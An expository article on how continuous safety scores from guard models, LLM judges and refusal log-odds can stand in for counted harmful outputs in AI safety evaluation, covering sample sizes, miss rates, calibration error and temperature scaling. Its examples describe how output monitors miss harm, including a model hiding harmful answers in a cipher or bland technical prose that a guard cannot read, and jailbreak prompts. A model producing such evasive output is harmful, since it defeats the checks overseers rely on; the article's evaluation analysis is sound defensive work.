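# Continuous safety scores as stand-ins for harmful-output outcomes in AI evaluation

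## Why evaluators use scores in place of counted failures

A safety evaluation estimates how often a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) produces harmful output. The outcome is whether a given output is harmful, yes or no, and people usually decide this by checking the output against a written standard. The evaluator wants to know the failure rate, which is the probability that an output drawn from a stated distribution of prompts and samples is harmful. A model's failure rate on ordinary customer questions differs from its rate on prompts that attackers wrote to break it. The samples matter too, because the model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

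Many evaluators give each output a number, such as a classifier's probability of harm or a grade from 1 to 10, and reason from these numbers instead of counting failures. Such a number is a safety score. It serves as a surrogate, a measurement that replaces the outcome because it is cheaper, quicker or more informative per sample. Surrogates are appealing mostly because counting rare events is expensive.

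### The price of counting

Suppose an evaluator draws n outputs independently, people label every one of them, and none turns out harmful. If the true failure rate were p, a clean run of that length would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate lies below p, the evaluator needs that probability to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

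(The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative.) Quality engineers call the formula the success-run theorem, and Jose (2023) gives its best-known value, which is that 59 tests without a failure support a failure rate under 5%. For a rate under 1%, Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* calculates 298.07, which rounds up to 299 tests. For 0.1%, the same formula gives 2,995. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of tests required is roughly 3/p, and every tenfold cut in the rate requires about ten times as many tests. Supporting a rate below one failure in a million takes about three million outputs without a failure.

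These are the most favourable cases, because they assume no failures. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, calculates that 29 trials without a failure establish a failure rate under 10% at 95% confidence, while a single failure raises the requirement to 46 trials. Collins also shows that 100 trials, even with no failures, are too few to support 99% confidence in a failure rate under 3%, which requires at least 152.

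In a safety evaluation, somebody has to read the output of each of these trials. At two minutes each, 2,995 outputs take one reader about a hundred hours, and each new version of the model requires a new set of trials. The formula also assumes independent draws, so 2,995 rewordings of twenty requests are a much smaller test than 2,995 independent requests. A count of zero failures also gives little information beyond the bound, because it is the same for a model that refused firmly 299 times and a model that came close to complying on half the prompts.

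### Measuring the distance to failure

Manufacturers faced this problem long ago. For example, a soft-drink bottler might buy glass bottles that must withstand 225 pounds per square inch. An inspector could bring each sampled bottle up to 225 and note whether it bursts, or keep raising the pressure until it bursts and record the figure. The second test distinguishes a bottle that failed at 230 from one that held until 290, while the first records both as passes.

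*Variables Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, works through this example with a plan designed to accept a shipment with 1% weak bottles 95% of the time and one with 6% weak bottles only 10% of the time. The plan requires a sample of 42 bottles. Their average strength is 255 with a standard deviation of 15, so the average is 2.0 standard deviations above the limit. The plan requires at least 1.905, so the bottler accepts the shipment. From the same measurements, the chapter estimates that about 2.1% of all the bottles fall below the limit. A sample of 42 would contain, on average, less than one weak bottle, so a count could hardly have produced that estimate. For a slightly stricter plan in the chapter, pass-or-fail inspection needs 172 items, while measurement needs 63, or only 21 if the inspector already knows how widely strengths vary.

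Measuring parts can require far fewer of them than counting failures. According to the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*, six measured parts are enough to show with 95% confidence that 95% of parts conform, provided that their average lies at least 3.707 sample standard deviations inside the limit. Counting needs 59 parts to show the same. If the average lies 6.612 standard deviations inside, the same six parts support a claim of 99.9%, for which counting needs 2,995. None of the six is anywhere near failing in that case, so nearly all the information about rare failures comes from the assumption that strengths follow a normal curve far out into the tail. The standards body ASTM (2010) states explicitly that its own sampling plans require measurements to be independent and identically distributed normal variables. Newcomer and Freeland (2013), in *A Margin Based Approach to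 Determining Sample Sizes via Tolerance Bounds*, extend the method to other curves, but the engineer still has to know which curve applies. When nobody knows, they recommend testing at least 30 units to find out, though 30 units show the middle of a distribution quite well and very little of what happens once in a thousand.

The bottle example also works because the bottler has fixed 225 as the point below which a bottle counts as a failure, which ties the measurement to the outcome. Miller (2015), in *An Overview of QMU at Sandia*, a set of slides on engineering margins, says that estimating the share of units that will fail takes both a credible distribution and a credible understanding of the pass/fail limit. Miller also asks whether a unit that misses its requirement would really fail in use. Engineers sometimes know the specification better than the point at which a unit breaks. The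 error in each measurement must also be small relative to the limits, as *Variables Sampling Plans* notes, or inspectors will wrongly accept and wrongly reject more often than planned.

A safety score has no such limit until someone establishes one. If a classifier gives an output 0.3, the number doesn't show whether harm starts at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.05, or whether it starts at any particular value. The score is also less closely tied to harm than a bottle's strength is to bursting. Weakness causes a bottle to burst, but a safety score is another program's assessment of a text and doesn't affect whether the text is harmful.

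### Three families of score

Evaluators use several kinds of instrument to produce scores, and *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many of them. Three kinds matter most for graded measurement.

Guard-model probabilities come from models that developers train specifically to classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Given a request for a phishing email and the answer to it, a guard model might assign probability 0.83 to the verdict "unsafe". The evaluator can keep the 0.83 as well as the verdict, which would be the same at 0.51 and at 0.99. The evaluator can read 0.83 as "83 in 100 such outputs are harmful" only if the score is calibrated, meaning that its value equals the observed frequency of harm among outputs with that score.

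Judge ratings come from a general language model that the evaluator prompts to grade another model's output. One template that Yang and colleagues describe uses a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means a refusal or an irrelevant reply and 10 means a reply that directly violates the guidelines and fully answers the task. An answer that names the ingredients of a poison but gives no quantities might get a 6. These ratings are ordinal, so the step from 6 to 7 need not add as much danger as the step from 2 to 3.

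Refusal log-odds are computed from the probabilities that the tested model assigns to each possible opening of its reply before it writes anything. Let r be the total probability of openings typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". The log-odds are then ln(r / (1 − r)), which is about 2.2 when r is 0.9, zero when r is 0.5, and about −2.2 when r is 0.1. The evaluator gets a graded score without generating an answer. Unlike most safety scores, this one falls as safety worsens.

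Refusal log-odds also measure harm only indirectly. A model can open with an apology and then comply, or agree and then produce nothing useful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) therefore uses two yes-or-no scores for each output. One records whether the text contains stock refusal phrases, and the other records whether a guard model classifies the content as safe or unsafe.

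### What the labels fix, and at what level

Scores from all three families need to be checked against an outcome, usually human labels. Annotators read the request and the output, apply a written standard and record yes or no, and evaluators then compare the scores with these labels. The labels depend heavily on the standard. One of the judge templates that Yang and colleagues collect counts a response as harmful if it promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions. Another requires harmful content that addresses the request in specific detail, and it classes as safe an answer that begins with "Sure" but never provides what was requested. Yang and colleagues themselves ask whether an output is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the requester. Instructions to human annotators can differ in the same ways, so a score that tracks harm well under a loose standard may track it badly under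 a strict one.

Scores also differ in whether they describe an output, a prompt or a system. A guard model's score of 0.83 describes one output. Refusal log-odds describe a prompt given to a particular model, as does the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a fixed prompt yields the unwanted behaviour when the answer is sampled at random. An average judge rating over a whole test set describes a system, as does the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which evaluators count the attack as having produced a harmful output.

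Averaging the ratings of individual outputs into a system-level score loses information. Two systems can have the same average judge rating of 2 out of 10 but different failure rates. If only outputs rated 10 are harmful, a system that gets a 2 on every output has a failure rate of zero, while a system that gets a 1 on eight outputs in nine and a 10 on the ninth has a failure rate of 11%.

### Comparing a score with the labels

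An evaluator turns a score into a pass or fail by picking a threshold, τ, and counting every output that scores above it as a failure. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 outputs, each with a score and a human label.

| | Harmful by human label | Harmless by human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above τ | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Score at or below τ | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

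Four ratios describe the performance of the score at this threshold:

- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful: 80/125, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the score flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the score flags: 45/900, or 5%.
- The miss rate below the threshold, m(τ), is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful all the same: 20/875, or about 2.3%.

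The 20 missed outputs are easy to misreport because they make up 20% of the harmful outputs but only 2.3% of the unflagged ones. Precision and m(τ) also depend on how common harmful outputs are. If only 1 output in 100 were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about 14% and m(τ) to about 0.2%.

False alarms loosen an upper bound on the failure rate, but missed harm can make it false. The score flags 12.5% of the outputs in the table, and 10% are harmful. An evaluator who reported 12.5% as a ceiling on the failure rate would be right, but only because the 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 misses. If a better classifier cut the false alarms to 10 and still missed the same 20 outputs, precision would rise to 89% and no other ratio would get worse, but the share of flagged outputs would fall to 9%, below the true failure rate. Any valid bound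 therefore has to allow for missed harm explicitly through m(τ).

The table above depends on the choice of threshold τ. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold by plotting recall against the false-positive rate as τ moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The table gives one point on this curve, (5%, 80%). The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a score unrelated to harm and 1 for a perfect ranking.

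AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every guard-model probability would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC is no evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. A guard model with a high AUROC can also miss some harmful outputs at every practical threshold. If 95 of 100 harmful outputs score above every harmless one and the other five score below every harmless one, the AUROC is 0.95, which most people would call excellent. Yet any threshold low enough to catch those five also flags every harmless output.

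### The link between score and harm

All these measures depend on the link function, g(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s), where S is the score and Y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. For the bottles, the equivalent function is a single step at 225, which the bottler knows because the bottler set it. For a safety score, the shape of g has to be estimated from data. It may not be monotone, meaning that the probability of harm may sometimes fall as the score rises, as it does in the example with five harmful outputs at the very bottom. It also may not be stable, so a curve fitted on one model's outputs may not hold for the next model, for prompts from a new attack, or after developers have trained a model to lower its score.

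Human labels show which outputs are harmful only among those people have read, and the important ones score below the threshold, where there seems to be least reason to look. To show by labels alone that fewer than 0.1% of those outputs are harmful, people would have to read 2,995 of them and find none harmful. The score was supposed to avoid this work, and doing it once is worthwhile only if the link between score and harm also holds for systems and prompts outside the sample.

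## How a bound on a score becomes a bound on a failure rate

The link function g(s) gives the probability of harm at each score, so a system's failure rate is the average of g over the scores that its outputs receive:

P(Y = 1) = E[g(S)].

This average depends on how often each score occurs and on how much harm goes with it (g). An evaluator can better estimate how often each score occurs by scoring more outputs, but needs labels to estimate g. The evaluator can combine scores and labels by splitting the outputs at a threshold and bounding the harm on each side, or by converting each score into a probability of harm and averaging the probabilities.

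### Splitting the outputs at a threshold

Every harmful output scores either above τ or not, so

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 and S > τ) + P(Y = 1 and S ≤ τ).

The harm above the threshold can't exceed P(S > τ), the share of outputs that the score flags, and it reaches that value only if every flagged output is harmful. The harm at or below the threshold equals m(τ) × P(S ≤ τ), which is at most m(τ). Therefore

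P(Y = 1) ≤ P(S > τ) + m(τ).

In the invented table of 1,000 outputs, the flagged share was 12.5% and the miss rate was 2.3%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 14.8%. The true rate is 10%, and the 45 false alarms account for 4.5 of the 4.8 points of difference. The better classifier raised only 10 false alarms, and its flagged share of 9% was below the true failure rate, so that share alone is not an upper bound. Adding its miss rate of 2.2% gives a valid bound of 11.2%.

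The inequality holds for any score, even random numbers, although the bound would then be useless. It requires a value for m(τ), which scoring more outputs cannot provide. Suppose an evaluator scores a million outputs and none exceeds τ. The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about three outputs in a million score above τ, but if 1% of the low-scoring outputs are harmful, the failure rate is still about 1%. An evaluator who fits a curve to the highest scores and extrapolates can claim even smaller probabilities, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, as it did for the bottles, and it still bounds only the flagged share.

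### What the bound costs in labels

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.2%, and allows 0.1% for the flagged share and 0.1% for the miss rate. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5%, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The success-run formula gives the sample size for each:

ln(0.025) / ln(0.999) = 3,687.03, which rounds up to 3,688.

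To bound the flagged share, a program must score 3,688 outputs and find none above τ. To bound the miss rate, people must label 3,688 outputs drawn at random from those at or below τ and find none harmful. Testing directly for a failure rate under 0.2% at 95% confidence takes only ln(0.05) / ln(0.998), or 1,497 labelled outputs, with no failures among them. At two minutes per output, labelling takes about 50 hours for the direct test and 123 hours for the miss rate.

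The evaluator can do better than an even split by scoring more outputs, since scoring takes little compute. Scoring millions of them could bring the bound on the flagged share close to zero, leaving almost all of the 0.2% and almost all of the permitted error for the miss rate. The number of labels then falls towards 1,497 but never below it. So this bound can't save any labels in a single evaluation unless the evaluator assumes something more about the score.

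These figures also assume that the labelled sample contains no harmful outputs. If it does contain some, the evaluator can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the exact binomial distribution. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies it to a closely related quantity, the error rate of a judge on cases where its uncertainty score is below a threshold. One harmful output among 3,688 raises the 97.5% bound on m(τ) from 0.1% to 0.15%, and getting back to 0.1% takes about 5,570 labels in total, with no second harmful output. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also gives a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/0.025) / 2n) to the observed rate. With 3,688 labels and no harmful outputs, this bound is 2.2%, more than twenty times the exact one, so the choice of formula matters a lot when failures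 are rare.

The evaluator also has to fix τ before seeing the labels, or account for the search over thresholds. If someone tries fifty thresholds and reports the one with the fewest misses, that low count is partly due to chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* therefore accepts a threshold only if the bound also holds at every lower one.

Lawyers run the same check when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over, and call the share of relevant documents in it the elusion rate. ACEDS, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, says the industry increasingly prefers this test, partly because recall is burdensome to estimate when relevant documents are rare. Hunton, a law firm, reports that a court found the test a reasonable and proportional way to learn what a keyword search had missed. Unlike lawyers,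 who usually work with one fixed collection of documents per lawsuit, safety evaluators face a new collection with every version of the model.

### Reusing the labels on a new version

The extra labelling saves labels overall if the evaluator can reuse the result. An evaluator who labels 3,688 low-scoring outputs once, and afterwards only runs the scorer, has used fewer labels by the third version, when direct testing would have taken 4,491 in total. The result can be reused only if m(τ) stays below 0.1% for each new version.

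m(τ) can change even when the link function g is stable, because m(τ) is the average of g over the scores below the threshold, and these scores can shift. Let τ be 0.3, and suppose that 0.02% of outputs scoring under 0.1 are harmful, as are 0.5% of those scoring between 0.1 and 0.3. If 95% of a model's unflagged outputs score under 0.1, then m(τ) is 0.044%. If only half of the next version's unflagged outputs score under 0.1, m(τ) rises to 0.26% and the old bound is false, although g hasn't changed and no output has crossed the threshold. The evaluator can see this change in the scores and reweight the labelled sample to match the new version.

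g can change without any change in the scores. Suppose two models each produce outputs that score 0.01 in 99% of cases and 0.6 in the other 1%, and half of the outputs at 0.6 are harmful for both models. The first model's low-scoring outputs are all refusals. The second model sometimes gives dangerous instructions in bland technical prose, which the classifier doesn't recognise as harmful, and 2% of its low-scoring outputs are harmful. The first model fails 0.5% of the time and the second about 2.5%, but their scores have the same distribution, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two models. Assuming a monotone link doesn't rule this out, because the link is monotone for each model.

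A judge's scores can relate differently to the truth for two systems even when both answer the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that this happens when the systems answer in different styles and the judge favours one style.

The link can also change when harm becomes more or less common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, distinguish the probability of a verdict given the truth, which describes how the judge behaves, from the probability of the truth given a verdict, which also depends on the base rate. The link function and the miss rate are both of the second kind. If a new system produced harm 30% of the time instead of the 10% in the table, m(τ) would rise from 2.3% to 8.3% even though the classifier behaved as before. Validation on a safe model is therefore too optimistic about a less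 safe one, where the evaluator most needs it to be accurate.

Lee and colleagues prefer to assume that the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs stay fixed, because evaluators use the same judge and instructions throughout. The assumption still holds when the base rate changes. It fails for the model with the bland prose, because the classifier catches a smaller share of that model's harmful outputs.

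*Just Ask Jev* (2026) shows that the link between a score and the failure rate can change from one benchmark to another. Jev is a model that assigns probabilities to alignment failures, and the paper reports its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Pooled over all the benchmarks, the ECE was 0.047, so the probabilities looked close to calibrated. Within single benchmarks, the median ECE was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated score would have shown 0.074 from sampling noise. On 24 of 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance would plausibly explain. Pooling hid these errors because the probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. Jev still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average probability missed the actual share of positive cases by a median of 12.5 percentage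 points. A standard correction that infers a new base rate from the scores alone made its decisions worse. An evaluator can test for such changes by labelling a few outputs from each new system, as Landesberg and Narayan do, but this requires some of the labelling that the score was meant to avoid.

### What monotonicity adds

If g never falls as the score rises, no output at or below τ carries more risk than one exactly at τ. This gives

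m(τ) ≤ g(τ)

for any mix of scores below the threshold. In the example with τ at 0.3, a cap of 0.5% covers both the version with a miss rate of 0.044% and the one with 0.26%. The evaluator can also choose where to look. Outputs in a narrow band just above τ are at least as risky on average as those at τ, so a low rate of harm in that band limits the risk of everything below it.

For rare failures, the bound is often too loose to help. If a guard model is calibrated and τ is 0.3, then g(τ) is 30%, and the bound on the failure rate exceeds 30% even if nearly every unflagged output is a plain refusal. The evaluator can lower τ until only one in a thousand outputs at that score is harmful, but then far more outputs score above τ. If 3% of all outputs do, the bound is 3.1%, however few of those are harmful. Confirming that g(τ) is below 0.1% also takes 3,688 labeled outputs with no harmful ones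 among them. This time the sample must come from the riskiest end of the unflagged range or just above it, where finding no harmful outputs is least likely.

Monotonicity is a natural assumption, and *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that larger forecasts should, on average, go with higher true probabilities. It can still fail for outputs that the scorer can't decode. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are in a simple cipher, that a guard model scores them at 0.01 because it can't decode them, and that half of them are harmful. An evaluator who labels thousands of outputs just above τ and finds them all harmless would conclude that m(τ) is below 0.1%, when it is about 1%. The link could be perfectly stable in this case, with the same cipher and the same undetected harm in every version. A random sample of 3,688 low-scoring outputs would contain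 about 37 harmful ones, so the sampling method would detect the harm that the monotone cap misses, provided that the annotators can decode the cipher.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) also warn that machine ratings of toxicity may not rise with human ratings. They use human-rated answers to set their cut-off, so their guarantee holds no matter how badly the machine ranks the answers.

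### Averaging calibrated scores

A single threshold treats an output that scores 0.29 like one that scores 0.001. The evaluator can keep this information by giving every output its own probability of harm. If the score is calibrated, then g(s) = s, and the formula at the start of the section becomes

P(Y = 1) = E[S],

so the average score is the failure rate. A score that isn't calibrated can be replaced by g(S), which always is, as *proxymate* (2026) sets out. The evaluator has to estimate g from labelled outputs, either by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve (Platt scaling) or by fitting the best non-decreasing step function (isotonic regression). *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* proves that the calibration error of the step function goes to zero as the labelled sample grows.

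This method needs no threshold and no worst-case assumption about flagged outputs, so false alarms don't inflate the result. It can also be more precise than counting. Suppose that g is 0.001 for 99% of outputs and 0.5 for the other 1%. The failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%.

When the evaluator counts failures, the variance per output is 0.00599 × (1 − 0.00599) = 0.00595. When the evaluator averages g instead, it is E[g(S)²] − 0.00599² = 0.00247, about 2.4 times smaller. A thousand scored outputs therefore estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 2,400 labelled ones, if the evaluator knows g exactly. The difference between the variances is the average of g(S)(1 − g(S)), which is the randomness left in the outcome once the score is known. Landesberg and Narayan show more generally that conditioning on the score never increases the variance.

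The variance figure can mislead, however. If a score carried no information, g would equal 0.6% for every output and the average of g would have no variance. The estimate would look perfectly precise because the evaluator had already put the answer into g. The uncertainty moves from the scored sample to the labelled sample that determined g. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark of 4,961 chatbot prompts, uncertainty about the calibration made up more than half of the total variance when 5% of the outputs had reference labels. Confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. GPT-5, not people, supplied the reference labels, so the result concerns agreement between two models.

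When failures are rare, the average is very sensitive to calibration at low scores. If g at the low score is 0.003 instead of 0.001, the failure rate is 0.8%, a third higher than the estimate. If g there is 0.011, an error of one percentage point, the failure rate is 1.6%, more than two and a half times the estimate. An error of ten points at the high score, where g might be 0.6 instead of 0.5, would add only 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, because just 1% of outputs score there.

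Evaluators usually report calibration as a single ECE, and the average score can't differ from the failure rate by more than that. An ECE of 0.01 would normally count as excellent, but it is just large enough to allow a difference between 0.6% and 1.6%. To estimate a failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, an evaluator would need to know that the ECE is below 0.001, which again means reading many low-scoring outputs. If the evaluator reads 1,000 of them and finds one harmful, the point estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound is 0.47%, which would put the overall failure rate at nearly 1%.

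The estimated average can be correct even if the calibrated score is wrong at some scores, as long as the errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan show that the estimate's error equals the average difference between the outcome and the calibrated score, so overestimates at some scores can offset underestimates at others. They note that this weaker condition does not guarantee accuracy for subgroups or in the tails. It can also fail if a new version produces more outputs whose risk the score understates.

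An evaluator who doesn't trust the calibration can correct the average score with prediction-powered inference, which averages the scores over a large sample and adds the average of (outcome − score) over a small labelled one. The result is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as both samples come from the system under test. In the example above, with perfect calibration and unlimited scored outputs, the correction would cut the labels needed by about 41%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a yes-or-no judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels by more than half. In the paper's experiments on general benchmarks, larger savings appeared only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones.

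### Why misses are worse than false alarms

Without a correction, false alarms and misses pull the flagged share in opposite directions. Dorner and colleagues call the resulting error the judge bias. With r for the failure rate, it is

P(S > τ) − r = (false-positive rate) × (1 − r) − (1 − recall) × r.

For the table, this is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 points. False alarms only loosen an upper bound on the failure rate, so at worst someone delays a safe model. Misses can make the bound false, and they can't be detected from the scores, however many there are. The roles are reversed for a lower bound on the failure rate, which false alarms can make false.

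The share of outputs a classifier flags is a ceiling on the failure rate only if there are at least as many false alarms as misses. Lee and colleagues calculate the failure rate at which the two are equal. For the table's classifier, this is r = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. At a failure rate of 30%, the classifier would flag only 27.5% of outputs, so it would be wrong to report that share as a ceiling. For the classifier with fewer false alarms, the two errors are equal at a failure rate of about 5%. An evaluator would therefore already need to know roughly how often the system fails to know whether the flagged share is a safe ceiling.

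A judge that usually agrees with human labels can still misestimate the failure rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the labels on a fraction a of outputs, its estimate can be biased by as much as 1 − a in either direction. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything agrees with the labels 99.9% of the time but estimates a failure rate of zero.

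Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, allow for both errors by moving the pass mark. To certify that failures are below a limit α, they require the judge's flagged share to be below

α′ = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × α,

less a margin for the uncertainty in both rates, which they estimate from a small human-labelled set. With the table's classifier and a limit of 10%, α′ is 12.5%, as the table would suggest. With a limit of 0.2%, α′ is 5.15%, while a model that never fails would have a flagged share of 5%. The whole test then turns on 0.15 points. By their formula, the evaluator would have to label about 57,000 harmless outputs to measure the false-positive rate well enough for a model that never fails to have an even chance of passing. Direct testing would pass the same model after 1,497. Feng and colleagues also caution that their normal approximations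 may lose precision for rare failures, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

Subtracting false alarms therefore makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge still estimates the failure rate more precisely than direct counting with the same number of labels. Roughly, the judge has to make mistakes less often than the system fails. For a judge that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, the failure rate has to be above about 1%, and for one that is right 99.9% of the time, above about 0.1%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark of general answer quality.

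Evaluators can further reduce the number of labels they need by assuming limits on the judge's errors, for example that its recall lies within a known range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into its estimate of the failure rate, which lowers the variance but adds a small bias. The gains are largest when labels are scarce, which is also when evaluators have the least data to check the assumed limits.

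## Guard-model probabilities tested for calibration

If an evaluator had calibrated probabilities of harm for a system's outputs, the average probability would be the system's failure rate. Guard models are an obvious source because they can produce a probability for every output they check. Since 2024, several research groups have compared these probabilities with labelled data.

### From two logits to a probability

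A guard model's prompt consists of a safety policy, the conversation to check and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing its answer, the model computes a number called a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a word more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits of the two verdict words and renormalise over them. With z_u for "unsafe" and z_s for "safe", this gives

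P(unsafe) = e^(z_u) / (e^(z_s) + e^(z_u)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = z_u − z_s.

The result depends only on the difference d. When d is 1.6, the result is 0.83, and when d is −4, it is 0.018. The calculation is the same for guards that answer "yes" or "no" instead.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the ECE, which studies of guard models generally compute from the guard's confidence, the probability it gives to its own verdict. An output with P(unsafe) = 0.02 gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.98, so confidence is never below 0.5. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

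ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|.

The table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented outputs.

| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 6.4 points |

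The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 8.4%. This guard is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

The ECE also doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms. In the top bin, 80 of the 800 verdicts are wrong. Suppose that 500 of the 800 are "safe" and 300 are "unsafe". The ECE is 8.4% whether the 80 errors are all missed harm or all false alarms, but in the first case 16% of the outputs that the guard scored at about 0.02 are harmful, and in the second case none are.

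An ECE based on confidence is therefore weaker than one that compares P(unsafe) directly with the frequency of harm. The direct comparison limits how far the average score can be from the failure rate. Suppose a guard gives 400 "safe" and 400 "unsafe" verdicts, all with 95% confidence. All the "unsafe" verdicts are right, but 40 of the outputs it calls safe are harmful. It is right 95% of the time, so its confidence-based ECE is zero. Its average P(unsafe) is 50%, but 55% of the outputs are harmful.

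### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Later work on guard calibration starts from Liu and colleagues' ICLR 2025 paper, which tests nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Six of the guards classify both users' prompts and models' answers, and three classify only answers. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues note that an ECE above 10% typically counts as poor.

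These averages combine very different results. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The appendix describes six of the nine guards as overconfident, but not MD-Judge or the two Aegis guards. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

The researchers also tested jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past a model's safeguards. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Most of this ECE came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% on harmful prompts means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. By the formula above, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from bins where WildGuard was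 right more often than its confidence implied.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. On answers to jailbreak prompts, Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% for Qwen and 39.4% for Zephyr. Only 62 answers came from Qwen and 33 from Zephyr, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, every guard's ECE varied by more than 11 points across the ten models. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's answers generalise badly to other models' answers. WildGuard was trained on a more varied set, but its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%.

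For an upper bound on the failure rate, the direction of the errors matters more than the ECE, and the Llama-Guard models mostly erred towards "safe". On the WildGuardMix benchmark, Llama-Guard3 flagged 3.5% of the 1,440 harmless answers and missed 35.6% of the 285 harmful ones. It therefore flagged about 13.6% of all answers, although 16.5% were harmful. About 6.8% of the answers it passed (those scoring below 0.5) were harmful.

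One experiment suggests that guard models partly rate the prompt when they are supposed to rate the answer. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every answer with a single space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama-Guard3's average probability for "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones. In an evaluation made up of harmful requests, this would cause harmless answers to be flagged and make the flagged share too high.

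### Rescaling the probabilities

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number T before computing the probability:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

The researcher chooses the temperature T that makes a set of known labels most probable. Values of T above 1 pull every probability towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 drops to 0.875 and a score of 0.02 rises to 0.125. The correction is symmetric, so fixing a guard that is overconfident only in its "safe" verdicts also changes its "unsafe" ones.

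Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the outputs, because if d₁ is larger than d₂, then d₁/T is larger than d₂/T. It also doesn't change the verdicts or the AUROC. If an evaluator had set the threshold at 0.3, the equivalent threshold after scaling would be 0.396, and the same harmful outputs would fall below it. A harmful output that scored lower than most refusals before scaling still does afterward, even if the probabilities are now well calibrated.

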